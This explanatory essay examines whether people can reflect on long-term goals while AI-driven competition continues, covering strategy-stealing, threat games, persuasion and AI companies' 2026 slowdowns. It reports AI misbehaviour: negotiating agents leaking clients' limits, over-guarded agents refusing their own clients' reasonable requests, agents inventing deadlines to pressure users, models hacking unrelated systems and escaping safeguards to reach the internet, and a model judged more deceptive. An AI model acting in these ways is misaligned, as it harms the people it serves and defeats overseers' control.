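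There is less evidence about ordinary advice to individuals. Babin and Chauhan (2026), in *Chatbot or Humanaut?*, found that people behaved more generously after advice from a person than after advice from AI. In a stag hunt, human advice raised by 14% the chance that people chose the strategy that was best for everyone. Jiang and Ye (2026), in *AI Assistance, Social Preferences, and Beliefs in Economic Games*, registered a more direct test, in which people make the same choices first alone and then with an AI assistant available. They planned to run it until the end of December 2026.

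### Why careful advisers could lose their users

Perhaps a popular adviser could look after all its users together. Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Really Playing?*, analyse a prisoner's dilemma in which one adviser serves 90% of the population and another serves 10%. Each adviser seeks the best result for its own clients as a group, and the clients follow its advice. Two players who cooperate lose 2 each, and two who defect lose 4 each. Someone who defects against a cooperator loses nothing, while the cooperator loses 5.

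The large adviser's clients mostly meet each other, so it tells them all to cooperate. The small adviser's clients mostly meet cooperators, so it tells them all to defect. On average the large adviser's clients lose 2.3 and the small one's lose 0.4. The model keeps each adviser's share of the population fixed, but a real client of the large adviser could switch alone and gain 1.9. If the game repeats, the advisers can keep each other cooperating by threatening to retaliate.

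In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) study what happens to such users over time. In their model, some people are selfish, while others want to cooperate with anyone who will cooperate with them. Nobody can see which type another person is. People can choose a "moral AI" that can only cooperate or one that leaves them free to defect, and everyone can see which AI the other person chose.

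1. People who want to cooperate choose the moral AI. This lets them trust each other, even if they would have been too few to risk cooperating without it.
2. Selfish people keep the unrestricted AI and take advantage of them.
3. Selfish people therefore earn more, and their share of the population grows.
4. Eventually there are so few cooperators left that nobody wants the moral AI.

The result changes if people can refuse to deal with anyone who uses the unrestricted AI. There is then an equilibrium in which everyone chooses the moral AI and selfish people earn no more than the rest, though other equilibria still favour the selfish. The mediators in *CoopEval* had a similar protection, because they could make their cooperation depend on who else had signed up. Alice can use this kind of protection if Bob needs to trade with her, but it won't help her if he only wants to reach the next star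 first.

### Giving careful actors a head start

If equal access favours Bob, someone could give Alice a better adviser, or the same one sooner. Security researchers do something similar when they report a software flaw to the people who can fix it before telling everyone else. An AI developer could offer a new model early to those who agree to reflect before they act.

Suppose Alice and Bob start at the same size and double every year, and a new adviser would let them double every six months. Alice gets it six months before Bob. When he gets it, she is 1.4 times his size, so she can stop growing for three months before he catches up. A more powerful adviser would allow her a longer pause, but in this simple model the pause is always shorter than the head start, because Bob is growing at the new speed by then.

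She could also spend the six months reflecting. Bob would still be growing at the old speed, so her share would fall to 41%. If he had got the new adviser when she did, her share would have fallen to 33%.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how long such a head start can last. The best of them are some months behind the best models overall. Whatever the leading developers decide, Bob can have an adviser as good as Alice's current one some months later, if he has the computing power to run it. Nobody can take it back or make him promise to wait before using it. A lead of some months could be valuable if reflection takes weeks, but it would do little for someone who needs a generation to reflect. Alice could stay ahead for longer only if she kept getting newer models.

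Someone also has to decide who counts as careful. The obvious candidates are developers and governments, but they are in the race themselves. Every applicant will claim to be careful, and a government can publish a thoughtful strategy while still rushing. Choosing the wrong applicant could be hard to undo if early access turns into lasting power. Even choosing the right one could backfire, because Bob would see Alice pulling ahead and have more reason to race.

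A developer could avoid judging anyone's character by making access depend on conduct, such as a pause that others can check. That would work only while the developer had something Bob couldn't get elsewhere.

The developer could also give everyone the advice about ends early and hold back the advice about means. Bob could then reflect as soon as Alice did, and neither could use the new model to grow faster in the meantime. But a model that reasons well about what to do with a galaxy will probably also be good at planning how to get there. The developer would have to stop it from answering questions about means, and users of an open-weight copy could remove that restriction.

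## Could AI systems compete for people while people deliberate?

Alice loses ground during her three years of thought because she stops claiming resources. If her AI systems kept claiming them for her, she could think for as long as she liked and then decide what to do with what they had won. Christiano calls this decoupling deliberation from competition. Deliberation here covers working out what we want, learning about the world and settling our disagreements, while competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. The two are decoupled when the outcome of the deliberation doesn't depend on the competition going on meanwhile.

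A pause is a special case, in which people finish deliberating before they start to compete. Christiano thinks a general pause is a lot to ask for, because Alice and Bob would have to stop not only fighting but also any economic development that could later give one of them an advantage. He therefore wants an approach that works while they keep competing.

People can already separate competing from deliberating to a limited extent, by competing now and planning to think later. But someone who spends thirty years getting rich before deciding what the money is for may be a different person by then. If AI systems did the competing, people wouldn't have to become good at it. Christiano expects people's own contribution to eventually be so small that it wouldn't matter whether they took part.

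Alice might still fall behind a little, for example because her AI systems sometimes stop to ask her what she wants. The table shows her share of the total if she and Bob start out equal and Bob doubles every year. (The rates are invented.)

| While Alice deliberates, her resources | Her share after 5 years | Her share after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| stop growing | 3% | about 3 in 100 million |
| grow a tenth more slowly than Bob's | 41% | 15% |
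| grow a hundredth more slowly than Bob's | 49% | 46% |

If the drag is as small as a hundredth, Alice can take a generation to think and keep nearly all of her share. So for decoupling to work, her AI systems have to compete almost as well without her as Bob's do with him.

### Serving someone who isn't there

We have assumed that Alice's adviser is accurate and loyal. To compete for her, an AI system must also stay loyal while it talks to people who want something else. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models on this. In one example, an agent is selling a used car and mustn't reveal that the owner would accept $12,000, however hard the buyer pushes. Nine of the models failed their clients in fewer than 20% of trials. Three failed in more than half, mostly because they had become so guarded that they refused their own clients' reasonable requests. Instructions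 and training that reduced one kind of failure tended to increase the other. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 revealing a user's budget while negotiating a rental.

Better systems may not have these faults. But Alice may not notice when her agent is doing badly, which is a harder problem. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then traded for them without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees were broadly satisfied, although one ended up with the same snowboard they already owned.

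Anthropic also ran two parallel markets in which each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model charged $2.68 more when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, which are large differences given the median price of $12. But people rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had represented them. If the same thing happened on a larger scale, Alice could get worse deals for years while she deliberated and only find out afterward.

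Her absence could also weaken her agent directly. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight models. Some agents had only a written description of what their user wanted, while others could consult a user (played by another model) throughout. The second group earned 13.7% more on average. The gain was 7.0% when the user gave guidance only at the beginning, and there was no gain when the user gave only unhelpful replies like "I'll leave it to you".

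So Alice could recover about half of the loss by briefing her agent properly before she left. The loss might also disappear as models improve, since Claude Sonnet 5 gained only 1.7% from having a user, which was not statistically significant. Staying involved would have drawbacks too. Agents with a user misbehaved towards the other side about twice as often as agents without one, and in 14.3% of games they misbehaved towards their own user, for instance by inventing a deadline to get a deal approved.

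A briefing can't cover everything, though. A reader of Christiano's essay on decoupling pointed out that in a strange enough situation, Alice may not know what she wants, and her AI agent may be unable to work it out. Suppose Bob's agent offers to permanently merge their territories under a single constitution. Alice's agent can't answer without knowing what she wants the territory for, which is what she went away to think about.

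Wei Dai thinks this problem is general. An AI system that defers to a person's present wishes also defers to their mistakes, so it may lose to one that plans directly for the long term. Christiano replies in the discussion under *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) that the instructions can be broad. Instead of telling her AI system to start a car company, Alice can tell it to acquire influence that she can later use to get whatever she wants. This seems a good answer for most commercial decisions, but it doesn't help with the merger.

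### Staying safe, and keeping options open

Alice's AI systems also have to protect Alice herself, because Bob's systems might attack her instead of her property. Christiano considers an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It doesn't need air or food, so it can threaten to release a plague or wreck the ecosystems that people depend on. People can't make quite the same threat in return, but they could threaten its power supply and factories, since machines depend on complicated infrastructure too. Christiano thinks AI systems could, as a last resort, put people into storage and revive them later. He expects that this almost certainly won't be necessary, and that most people would hate living in a world where it was.

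The fighting might also spread further than anyone intended. Paliskara and colleagues note that agents with incompatible goals can easily end up in a "turf war". If nobody is watching the agents closely, Alice and Bob could return to find a conflict that neither would have started.

Finally, what the AI systems win for Alice has to stay useful until she knows what she wants. Christiano calls this flexible influence, meaning power or resources that people can decide later how to use. Money, energy and computers are flexible, as long as others still respect Alice's ownership of them. An uninhabited star is flexible too, but once a million people live around it, Alice can no longer choose to keep it empty, because the inhabitants have wishes and perhaps rights of their own.

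Political influence is often inflexible. In Christiano's example, a parliament has obscure rules that allow clever manoeuvres in favour of particular values. If Bob knows what he values, his AI system can use those rules to get his values written into law. Alice hasn't settled on her values yet, so at best her AI system can try to keep the law open to amendment.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

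Even with safe, loyal AI systems and flexible resources, Alice needs to be able to win as much as Bob. The strategy-stealing assumption is that she can. In Christiano's version, for any strategy that an unaligned AI (one that doesn't share people's goals) could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size can use an analogous one to gain a similar amount of flexible influence. For example, if the AI gets rich by building factories, people can have their own AI systems build factories, and the profits go to the people instead.

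Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. The people could divide into 99 groups, each as powerful as the AI, and each group could do whatever the AI does. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so people together should end up with 99% of the total influence.

Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* proves this for a simplified game with two conditions:

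- **Unit sum.** The players divide a fixed total. Whatever one of them gains, the others lose, and nothing they do can make the total smaller.
- **Symmetry.** A player's share depends on what everybody does, not on who the player is. If two players swapped actions, they would swap shares.

Taylor shows that if a coalition has at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for any whole number k above 1, it can get at least (k − 1)/k of the total on average, whatever the circumstances. The proof follows the reasoning above. With k = 100, the coalition splits into 99 groups of the same size as its opponent, and each group independently chooses its actions with the same probabilities as the opponent. The opponent and the 99 groups are then in the same position, so each gets a hundredth of the total on average.

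The theorem also covers Alice when k = 2, so if she has half of the power, she can expect to keep half. But the theorem guarantees nothing to a minority, and Taylor gives an example of a game in which any majority can take almost everything. So Alice loses this guarantee if she deliberates alone for three years and hands over to her AI systems only after falling to a ninth of the total. To keep it, she has to begin decoupling before she falls behind.

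Taylor also points out that Alice has to know Bob's strategy to copy it, and that the right way to gather resources depends on where you are. If Bob gets rich by mining the asteroid next to him, Alice can't mine the same asteroid. Her AI system has to work out an equivalent strategy for her own location, and Taylor doesn't find it obvious how to do that.

Christiano thinks the fixed total is roughly realistic for the very long run. Stars change over billions of years, while our decisions speed up or delay people's arrival at them by only decades, so we mostly affect who gets which share. He concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption "isn't really true", but is close enough that we can act as if it were and then look for exceptions. Twenty-three readers of the essay estimated how likely he was to be right about this, and the median was 28%.

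Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. The most important is that people might not be able to build AI systems that serve them, though we have assumed that they can. The table gives some of the others.

| Advantage | Example | How much it worried Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to make threats | An actor with 1% of the power threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half | It could be a big deal |
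| Recklessness | An actor that doesn't mind extinction uses productive but dangerous technology | Probably not much |
| Simple goals | Actors whose goals are easy to write down merge into one efficient bloc | Probably not much |
| Saving | An AI invests everything it has, while people spend most of theirs on living well | Probably not much, but he wasn't confident |
| Effective institutions | Large organisations work best when they pursue short-term targets, so those targets win | A real problem, but smaller than AI alignment |

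An AI can gain a larger share of resources by saving more than everyone else. If it starts with 1% of the resources and invests all of them, while everyone else invests a tenth of theirs, it will own about 9% of what gets invested. Alice likewise loses share to Bob if she spends more on the present than he does, whether or not she is deliberating. People who hold a large majority of the power don't always need to match the minority's saving, because they could tax savers or stop the minority from doing harm. Alice may not have those options if she holds only half of the power.

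### Wei Dai's game

Wei Dai describes a case in which one player threatens to destroy everything, even though both players are perfectly rational and neither is a fanatic. They differ only in how much they mind losing to each other.

| Result | Value to Alice | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice wins | 3 | 0 |
| Bob wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

Alice would like to win but thinks the world would be fairly good if Bob did. Bob sees no value in a world where Alice wins. Alice moves first, and has a button that gives her a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both lose. She can press it, pass, or surrender and let Bob win. If she passes, Bob gets the same choices, and pressing gives him a 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

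To find out what happens, we start with Bob's turn.

1. If Bob presses, he can expect 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. If he passes, he can expect 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If he surrenders, he gets 0. So he will press.
2. Alice can see this coming. If she passes, Bob presses, and she can expect 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.
3. If she presses first, she can expect 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.
4. If she surrenders, she gets 2 for certain. So she surrenders.

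Bob wins without pressing his button. Alice's button works as well as his, but she can't use it as a threat because pressing it is worse for her than letting him win. Moving second wouldn't help her either, because Bob would press at once. He would again expect 1.8 instead of 1.5, and Alice would get 1.2.

Only the unit-sum condition fails, because the values in the table add up to 3 if Alice wins, 5 if Bob wins and 0 if both lose. Since the players can both lose, a player can gain by risking that outcome, and the one who minds the other's victory less has the advantage. In a game with a fixed total, the players can't both lose, so neither can gain by risking it.

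A better AI system wouldn't help Alice, because one that acts in her interest and calculates correctly will surrender on her behalf. Bob also has no reason to make an agreement with her, because he is already getting his best possible result. If they both passed, Alice would be better off (she could expect 2.5), but Bob would be worse off.

Agreement becomes useful if Alice likes Bob's values less, so that a victory for Bob is worth only 1.5 to her. She then does best by pressing the button, which gives her an expected 1.8 and Bob nothing, with a 40% risk that both lose. If they could bind themselves to pass, she could expect 2.25 and Bob 1.5, so both would agree to do so. The lesson for decoupling is that AI systems that compete freely might run terrible risks that their owners would gladly have agreed to avoid. When the systems avoid such risks, it may be because the more scrupulous side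 gave in.

People disagree about how often real competition is like this. One participant in the discussion of Dai's game argues that once AI systems reliably serve their owners, the contest is mostly unit-sum for people who care about distant resources. The participant allows exceptions such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Dai replies that the possibility of a large war breaks the condition even if no war happens. Dai also thinks rivals may use up much of what they own to claim more, which would make settling space a negative-sum race.

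The participant's argument is about which resources survive, while Dai's is about who can credibly threaten them. Dai seems right that easy negotiation doesn't restore the strategy-stealing assumption, because in the original game the players reach an efficient result without destroying anything and Alice still does badly. But how much she loses depends on how much she dislikes Bob's victory. She surrenders only because she values his victory two thirds as much as her own.

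### Rivals who only want to grow

Some rivals may care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. Carlsmith calls them "locusts", though he later regretted the name and suggested the less insulting "power maximizer".

Unlike a locust, the AI that wants paperclips dislikes waste as much as Alice does, because it wants to make something out of the resources it gets. Suppose Alice and this AI could each reach the next galaxy 1% faster by burning the one they are in. If both did this, both would lose, so each would gladly sign an agreement not to. A locust wants to consume the galaxy anyway, so it would burn it and give up nothing for the extra speed.

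Alice can't copy this strategy without destroying what she is competing for. She also has nothing to offer the locust in exchange for stopping, because stopping would mean giving up its goal, not just a wasteful way of reaching it. The same problem arises in an arms race with Carlsmith's locusts, who love building weapons, whereas two ordinary rivals would both prefer smaller arsenals.

Carlsmith concedes that he chose the locusts' values to make the problem as hard as possible, and no such agents exist today. But he sees a gradual trend towards agents like them, because competition may favour those who come to value power for its own sake. He thinks the best futures would probably require some limits on this kind of competition, although the amount of control that might take frightens him.

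One reader of the talk thinks the danger is smaller than this suggests, putting the chance that defence is easier than attack in space at perhaps 80%. Star systems are far apart and hard to reach, so whoever arrives first could hold them with a small part of their resources. If defence is easier, Alice could leave the locusts alone and lose little. If it isn't, they might take everything, so on this estimate letting them compete freely loses about 20% of the future's value on average.

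That is still a great deal to lose, and the estimate is only a guess. The reader mentions that the most efficient structures in space might be too large to dodge incoming fire, which would make them hard to defend. The reader also thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that an agent could cause vacuum decay. A locust might not want to cause it, but ordinary defences wouldn't protect Alice from anyone who did.

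Even if defence is easy, it protects only what Alice already holds. Speed still matters for claiming new galaxies. The reader argues that probes can reach nearly the speed of light with a tiny fraction of the available energy, so a locust that burned a whole galaxy could go hardly any faster. But small differences in speed matter over long distances, because over a billion light years, a probe travelling at 99.9% of the speed of light arrives about a million years after one travelling at almost exactly the speed of light.

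A generation of thought before launch is a trivial delay in reaching the most distant galaxies, but Alice could lose the nearest stars by waiting that long. Decoupling helps because her AI systems can claim those stars while she thinks. Christiano guesses that speed will at first matter mainly for claiming nearby stars, and that people will probably stop awarding stars to whoever arrives first before settlement begins.

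### Persuasion

While Alice deliberates and her AI systems compete elsewhere, she will probably want to talk to Bob. Christiano considers persuasion the most troublesome limit on decoupling because it is part of both deliberation and competition. Alice needs other people's arguments, since they know things she doesn't and can keep her from going badly wrong by herself, but Bob can use the same conversations to change what she wants.

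Her AI systems make this more tempting. They use her resources for whatever she wants, so if Bob changes her mind, he can take control of everything they have won and doesn't need to defeat them.

AI systems are already good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that frontier AI was more persuasive in written conversations than human experts who had prepared and had an incentive to do well. In an experiment reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), conversations with AI models that argued in favour of immigration shifted people's views by 0.203 points on the scale used, about 50% more than the 0.135-point shift from human persuasion.

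In both experiments the AI models persuaded people through written conversations, and humans may be more persuasive in person. How often someone hears a message may also matter more than how persuasive it is each time. Most importantly for Alice, the participants didn't have their own loyal AI system to tell them what the other side had left out. Labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't made them less persuasive, but a good adviser could do much more than label them.

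Even so, the adviser would have to decide which of Bob's arguments to let through. If it blocked only false claims, Bob could still mislead Alice by carefully selecting true ones. If it blocked everything likely to change her mind, she would stop learning from him. To show her only the arguments she would accept after more reflection, it would first have to know what she would conclude.

Some values may also be easier to spread than others. Christiano imagines that it might be easier to convince people to "maximize the complexity of the universe" than to accept something subtler. In that case Bob could gain supporters in a way that Alice couldn't copy, however good her AI systems were. Christiano adds that if someone found a persuasive argument by searching through every possible one, its success wouldn't reassure him that it was right.

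The threat of manipulation can restart the race that decoupling was supposed to end. If Alice and Bob each fear that the other will soon be clever enough to manipulate them, both have a reason to enhance their own minds faster than they would like, or to trust AI systems before they have checked them.

Christiano suggests that people could deliberate apart, perhaps for a very long time, while their AI systems kept trading. When they met again, some might have become hostile, and the others could not easily tell. They could share records of what happened to them while apart, but Christiano calls ideas like this exotic. They could instead agree at the start not to race ahead or use certain kinds of manipulation. Someone would then have to define manipulation, and Dai thinks almost nobody is working on that.

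Another reader pointed out that small groups whose members trust each other could go on talking. They might reach excellent conclusions and then find that nobody outside the group would listen, for fear of being manipulated. Decoupling would then have protected reflection within each group but prevented the groups from reflecting together.

### A deal that gets harder to make

Christiano admits that competition and deliberation are also linked through bargaining. Alice and Bob must spend much of their deliberation working out how to live with each other's values, and the terms each will accept depend on how powerful each of them is. If they talk at a comfortable human speed while their AI systems compete as fast as possible, they may learn who has won before they have agreed on anything.

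This can happen even if strategy-stealing works perfectly, because Taylor's theorem guarantees only an average. Suppose Alice and Bob have equally good AI systems, and luck decides which of them ends up with 90% of the resources. On average, each gets half. Before the result is known, both might want to promise that whoever wins will treat the loser well. Afterwards, the winner has much less reason to make that promise, and the loser has only 10% of the resources to bargain with.

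They could make the promise early, while neither knows who will win, but then they would have to agree on it before doing most of their thinking. Christiano has no real solution to this, though it worries him less than persuasion does. The merger that Bob's agent proposed raises a similar difficulty. If Alice refuses to consider any binding deal until she has finished deliberating, Bob may no longer be willing to offer good terms.

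### How much of a pause is still needed?

Decoupling works best for ordinary economic competition. If Alice's AI systems can run her factories and invest her profits nearly as well as Bob's, and the law protects what they earn, she doesn't need Bob to stop working while she thinks. This removes the largest part of what individuals would lose by waiting. It matters most if reflection takes decades, because a complete pause would be hardest to maintain for that long.

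Having AI systems compete for people helps much less with decisions that would fix how people live, such as adopting a permanent constitution or creating new populations. Alice can't delegate those decisions to her AI systems without also delegating some of her reflection. She and Bob could postpone them while everything else continues. They would also need to restrain threats against each other's lives and the use of AI to manipulate each other, and to agree on what the winner would owe the loser.

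So they would still need an agreement, but a narrower one than a general pause. It might be easier to accept because neither would have to give up economic growth, but it would still favor some over others. Christiano expects conflict between people who would rather pause and people who would rather decouple, since a pause that made AI or military power less valuable would change who was ahead. Limits on persuasion would hurt whoever had the most money for advertising or the catchiest ideology, and they might use those advantages before the limits took effect.

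A locust wouldn't keep either kind of agreement. If Alice paused alone, she would have few resources left to resist one, but if her AI systems kept competing while she thought, she might at least be strong enough to defend what she had.

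## What happened when AI companies tried to slow down?

In 2026 the leading AI companies postponed training runs, held back finished models and asked governments to slow the whole industry down. They wanted time to test their models, protect them from theft and stop them breaking into other people's computers. No company stopped work so that people could decide what future to aim for, but these delays are still the nearest evidence available, because a company that waits can lose ground to its rivals however it spends the time.

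Companies can probably delay more easily for safety than for reflection. A safety delay can end when a model passes its tests, and it can benefit the company by preventing an accident that would have driven customers away. Reflection has no such test, and the company itself may gain little from it. So if competition keeps companies from delaying even for safety, that supports the argument from competition, but if they do delay for safety, that counts against the argument only weakly.

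### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for handling AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a clause under which the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI set itself four conditions:

- It must first confirm that the risks have really changed.
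- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time. The third condition is weaker than it looks. Suppose, using invented figures, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable system whose safeguards stop only 50%. People who want dangerous help will go to the rival, so OpenAI could let its safeguards weaken until they stop only 60% without adding much to the total risk, and they would still be better than the rival's. The least careful company with a good enough model would then be lowering everyone's standards, much as Bob's quick claims shortened Alice's reviews.

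But the clause only gives OpenAI permission. It is evidence that the company expected this kind of pressure, not that it gave way.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The promise applied regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. Semafor quoted an executive who thought it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

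The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains why the company gave up the promise. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

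Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay depend on its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers or double the normal rate of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
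| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A careless competitor is close behind or ahead | Nothing specific |

Anthropic will wait if it loses little by waiting, or if its rivals are being careful too. The last row is the situation that matters for Alice and Bob. Anthropic says that it would "strongly consider pausing" even then, and it amended the policy in April to make this clearer. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the company had basically given up on hard commitments, though he gave it credit for admitting this before it broke one.

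A company can keep its freedom to race and still choose to wait, as Anthropic did nine months later. But rivals can't rely on that choice as they could on a promise. If Bob would wait only if he were confident that Alice would, hearing that she will strongly consider it doesn't help him much. Anthropic also concedes that it often won't know enough to tell which row of the table applies.

### Ethics review at four companies

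Companies can also keep their rules but stop listening to the people who apply them. Frimpong (2026) looked for this at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*. "Ethics suppression" here means having a formal ethical review process that has little effect on what the company does.

Frimpong read company policies, public statements, news reports and academic work, and sorted the evidence by hand under five headings: ethics structures, their authority over decisions, competitive pressure, the ability of staff to raise concerns, and whether ethical review kept its influence. Frimpong reported a pattern only when several independent sources supported it.

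Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft all had visible ethics structures, but reviewers often advised instead of deciding, and they had less time as competition increased. Google dismissed two prominent ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and divided responsibility for ethics among so many units that disputes became hard to settle. Prominent safety researchers left OpenAI. Meta's oversight often addressed problems after a release instead of preventing them. Microsoft had well-developed review procedures and less visible conflict, although Frimpong thinks it faced the same pressures.

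Frimpong acknowledges that the study relies on one researcher's reading of public documents, without interviews or internal records. The choice of companies is a bigger problem. Frimpong picked companies that faced strong competition and had already had public disputes over governance, so the study can't compare them with companies that had less competition or fewer disputes. Some of the disputes may also have had other causes. For example, Google dismissed Gebru and Mitchell before the release of ChatGPT set off the current race. The study makes it plausible that competition can weaken a review without anyone abolishing it, but it can't show how often this happens or how much competition contributes.

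### From the July letter to the November essay

The companies' behaviour in 2026 is better evidence than their policies. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

OpenAI slowed down in August after finding that one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that another, called Astra, seemed close to a critical level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training that was preparing models for release for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on hold and began rewriting its safety rules, the Preparedness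 Framework. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. This could eventually cost OpenAI more than the two-week pause did, because it has to keep paying for the monitoring.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

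Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee to work inside them, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for anyone else. Amodei thought that an extra year or two spent making AI systems safer could greatly reduce the danger. He also briefly mentioned reflection, saying that a slower pace would leave more time for "the necessary public deliberations".

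Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all backed the call. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) described this as rare agreement between competing companies, but noted that other forces were still pushing to speed up.

Even companies that want to slow down together may struggle to do so legally. Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back, because such agreements usually hurt customers. Amodei had warned that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. He had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. On 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal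 agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

The suit is only an allegation, but even if it fails, it could discourage companies from discussing a pause. If Alice and Bob are companies, they both risk a lawsuit by discussing one, but not by racing without talking to each other. The law makes it harder for them to reach the outcome they both prefer.

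OpenAI kept holding back models on its own. In September it delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether it behaved as its developers intended (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 28 September). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

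This is the clearest case of a company giving up something valuable. OpenAI held back a finished model that already had a release date, even though its rivals were still releasing models. But it held back only briefly, releasing a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Customers would also have disliked the first model's faults, whereas they might not notice any faults in a model that is too hasty about the long-run future.

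In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law and announced what Anthropic would do in the meantime. He still considered it "infeasible and undesirable" to stop AI development altogether. The law would require a waiting period between building a stronger AI model and using it to improve the next one. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend. The aim is to prevent AI systems from building a series of successors with no human understanding or involvement.

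Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version by itself. It has also postponed pre-training its next frontier model, the first and largest stage of training, from November until at least January 2027. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that no specific incident prompted the delay. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to alignment and other safety projects. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) noted that the company may wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic had already held back some public releases and limited its own staff's use of a new model.

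Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal the same day. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But they want competition to continue, because they think it drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

### How much time would these delays buy?

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, estimated the effects a day later. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives results for two milestones. AI fully automates AI research at the first and can do nearly all white-collar work at the second.

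| Delay | Full automation of AI research comes later by | Automation of nearly all white-collar work comes later by |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

In the model, postponing pre-training by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small partly because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, and because the delay happens once, whereas a waiting period applies each time a new AI model is ready.

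All these figures are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes. The estimate for the 60 to 90 day period assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland calls this generous, since Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. The estimate for the 14-day period assumes that it stays in force throughout the rapid progress Lifland expects, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

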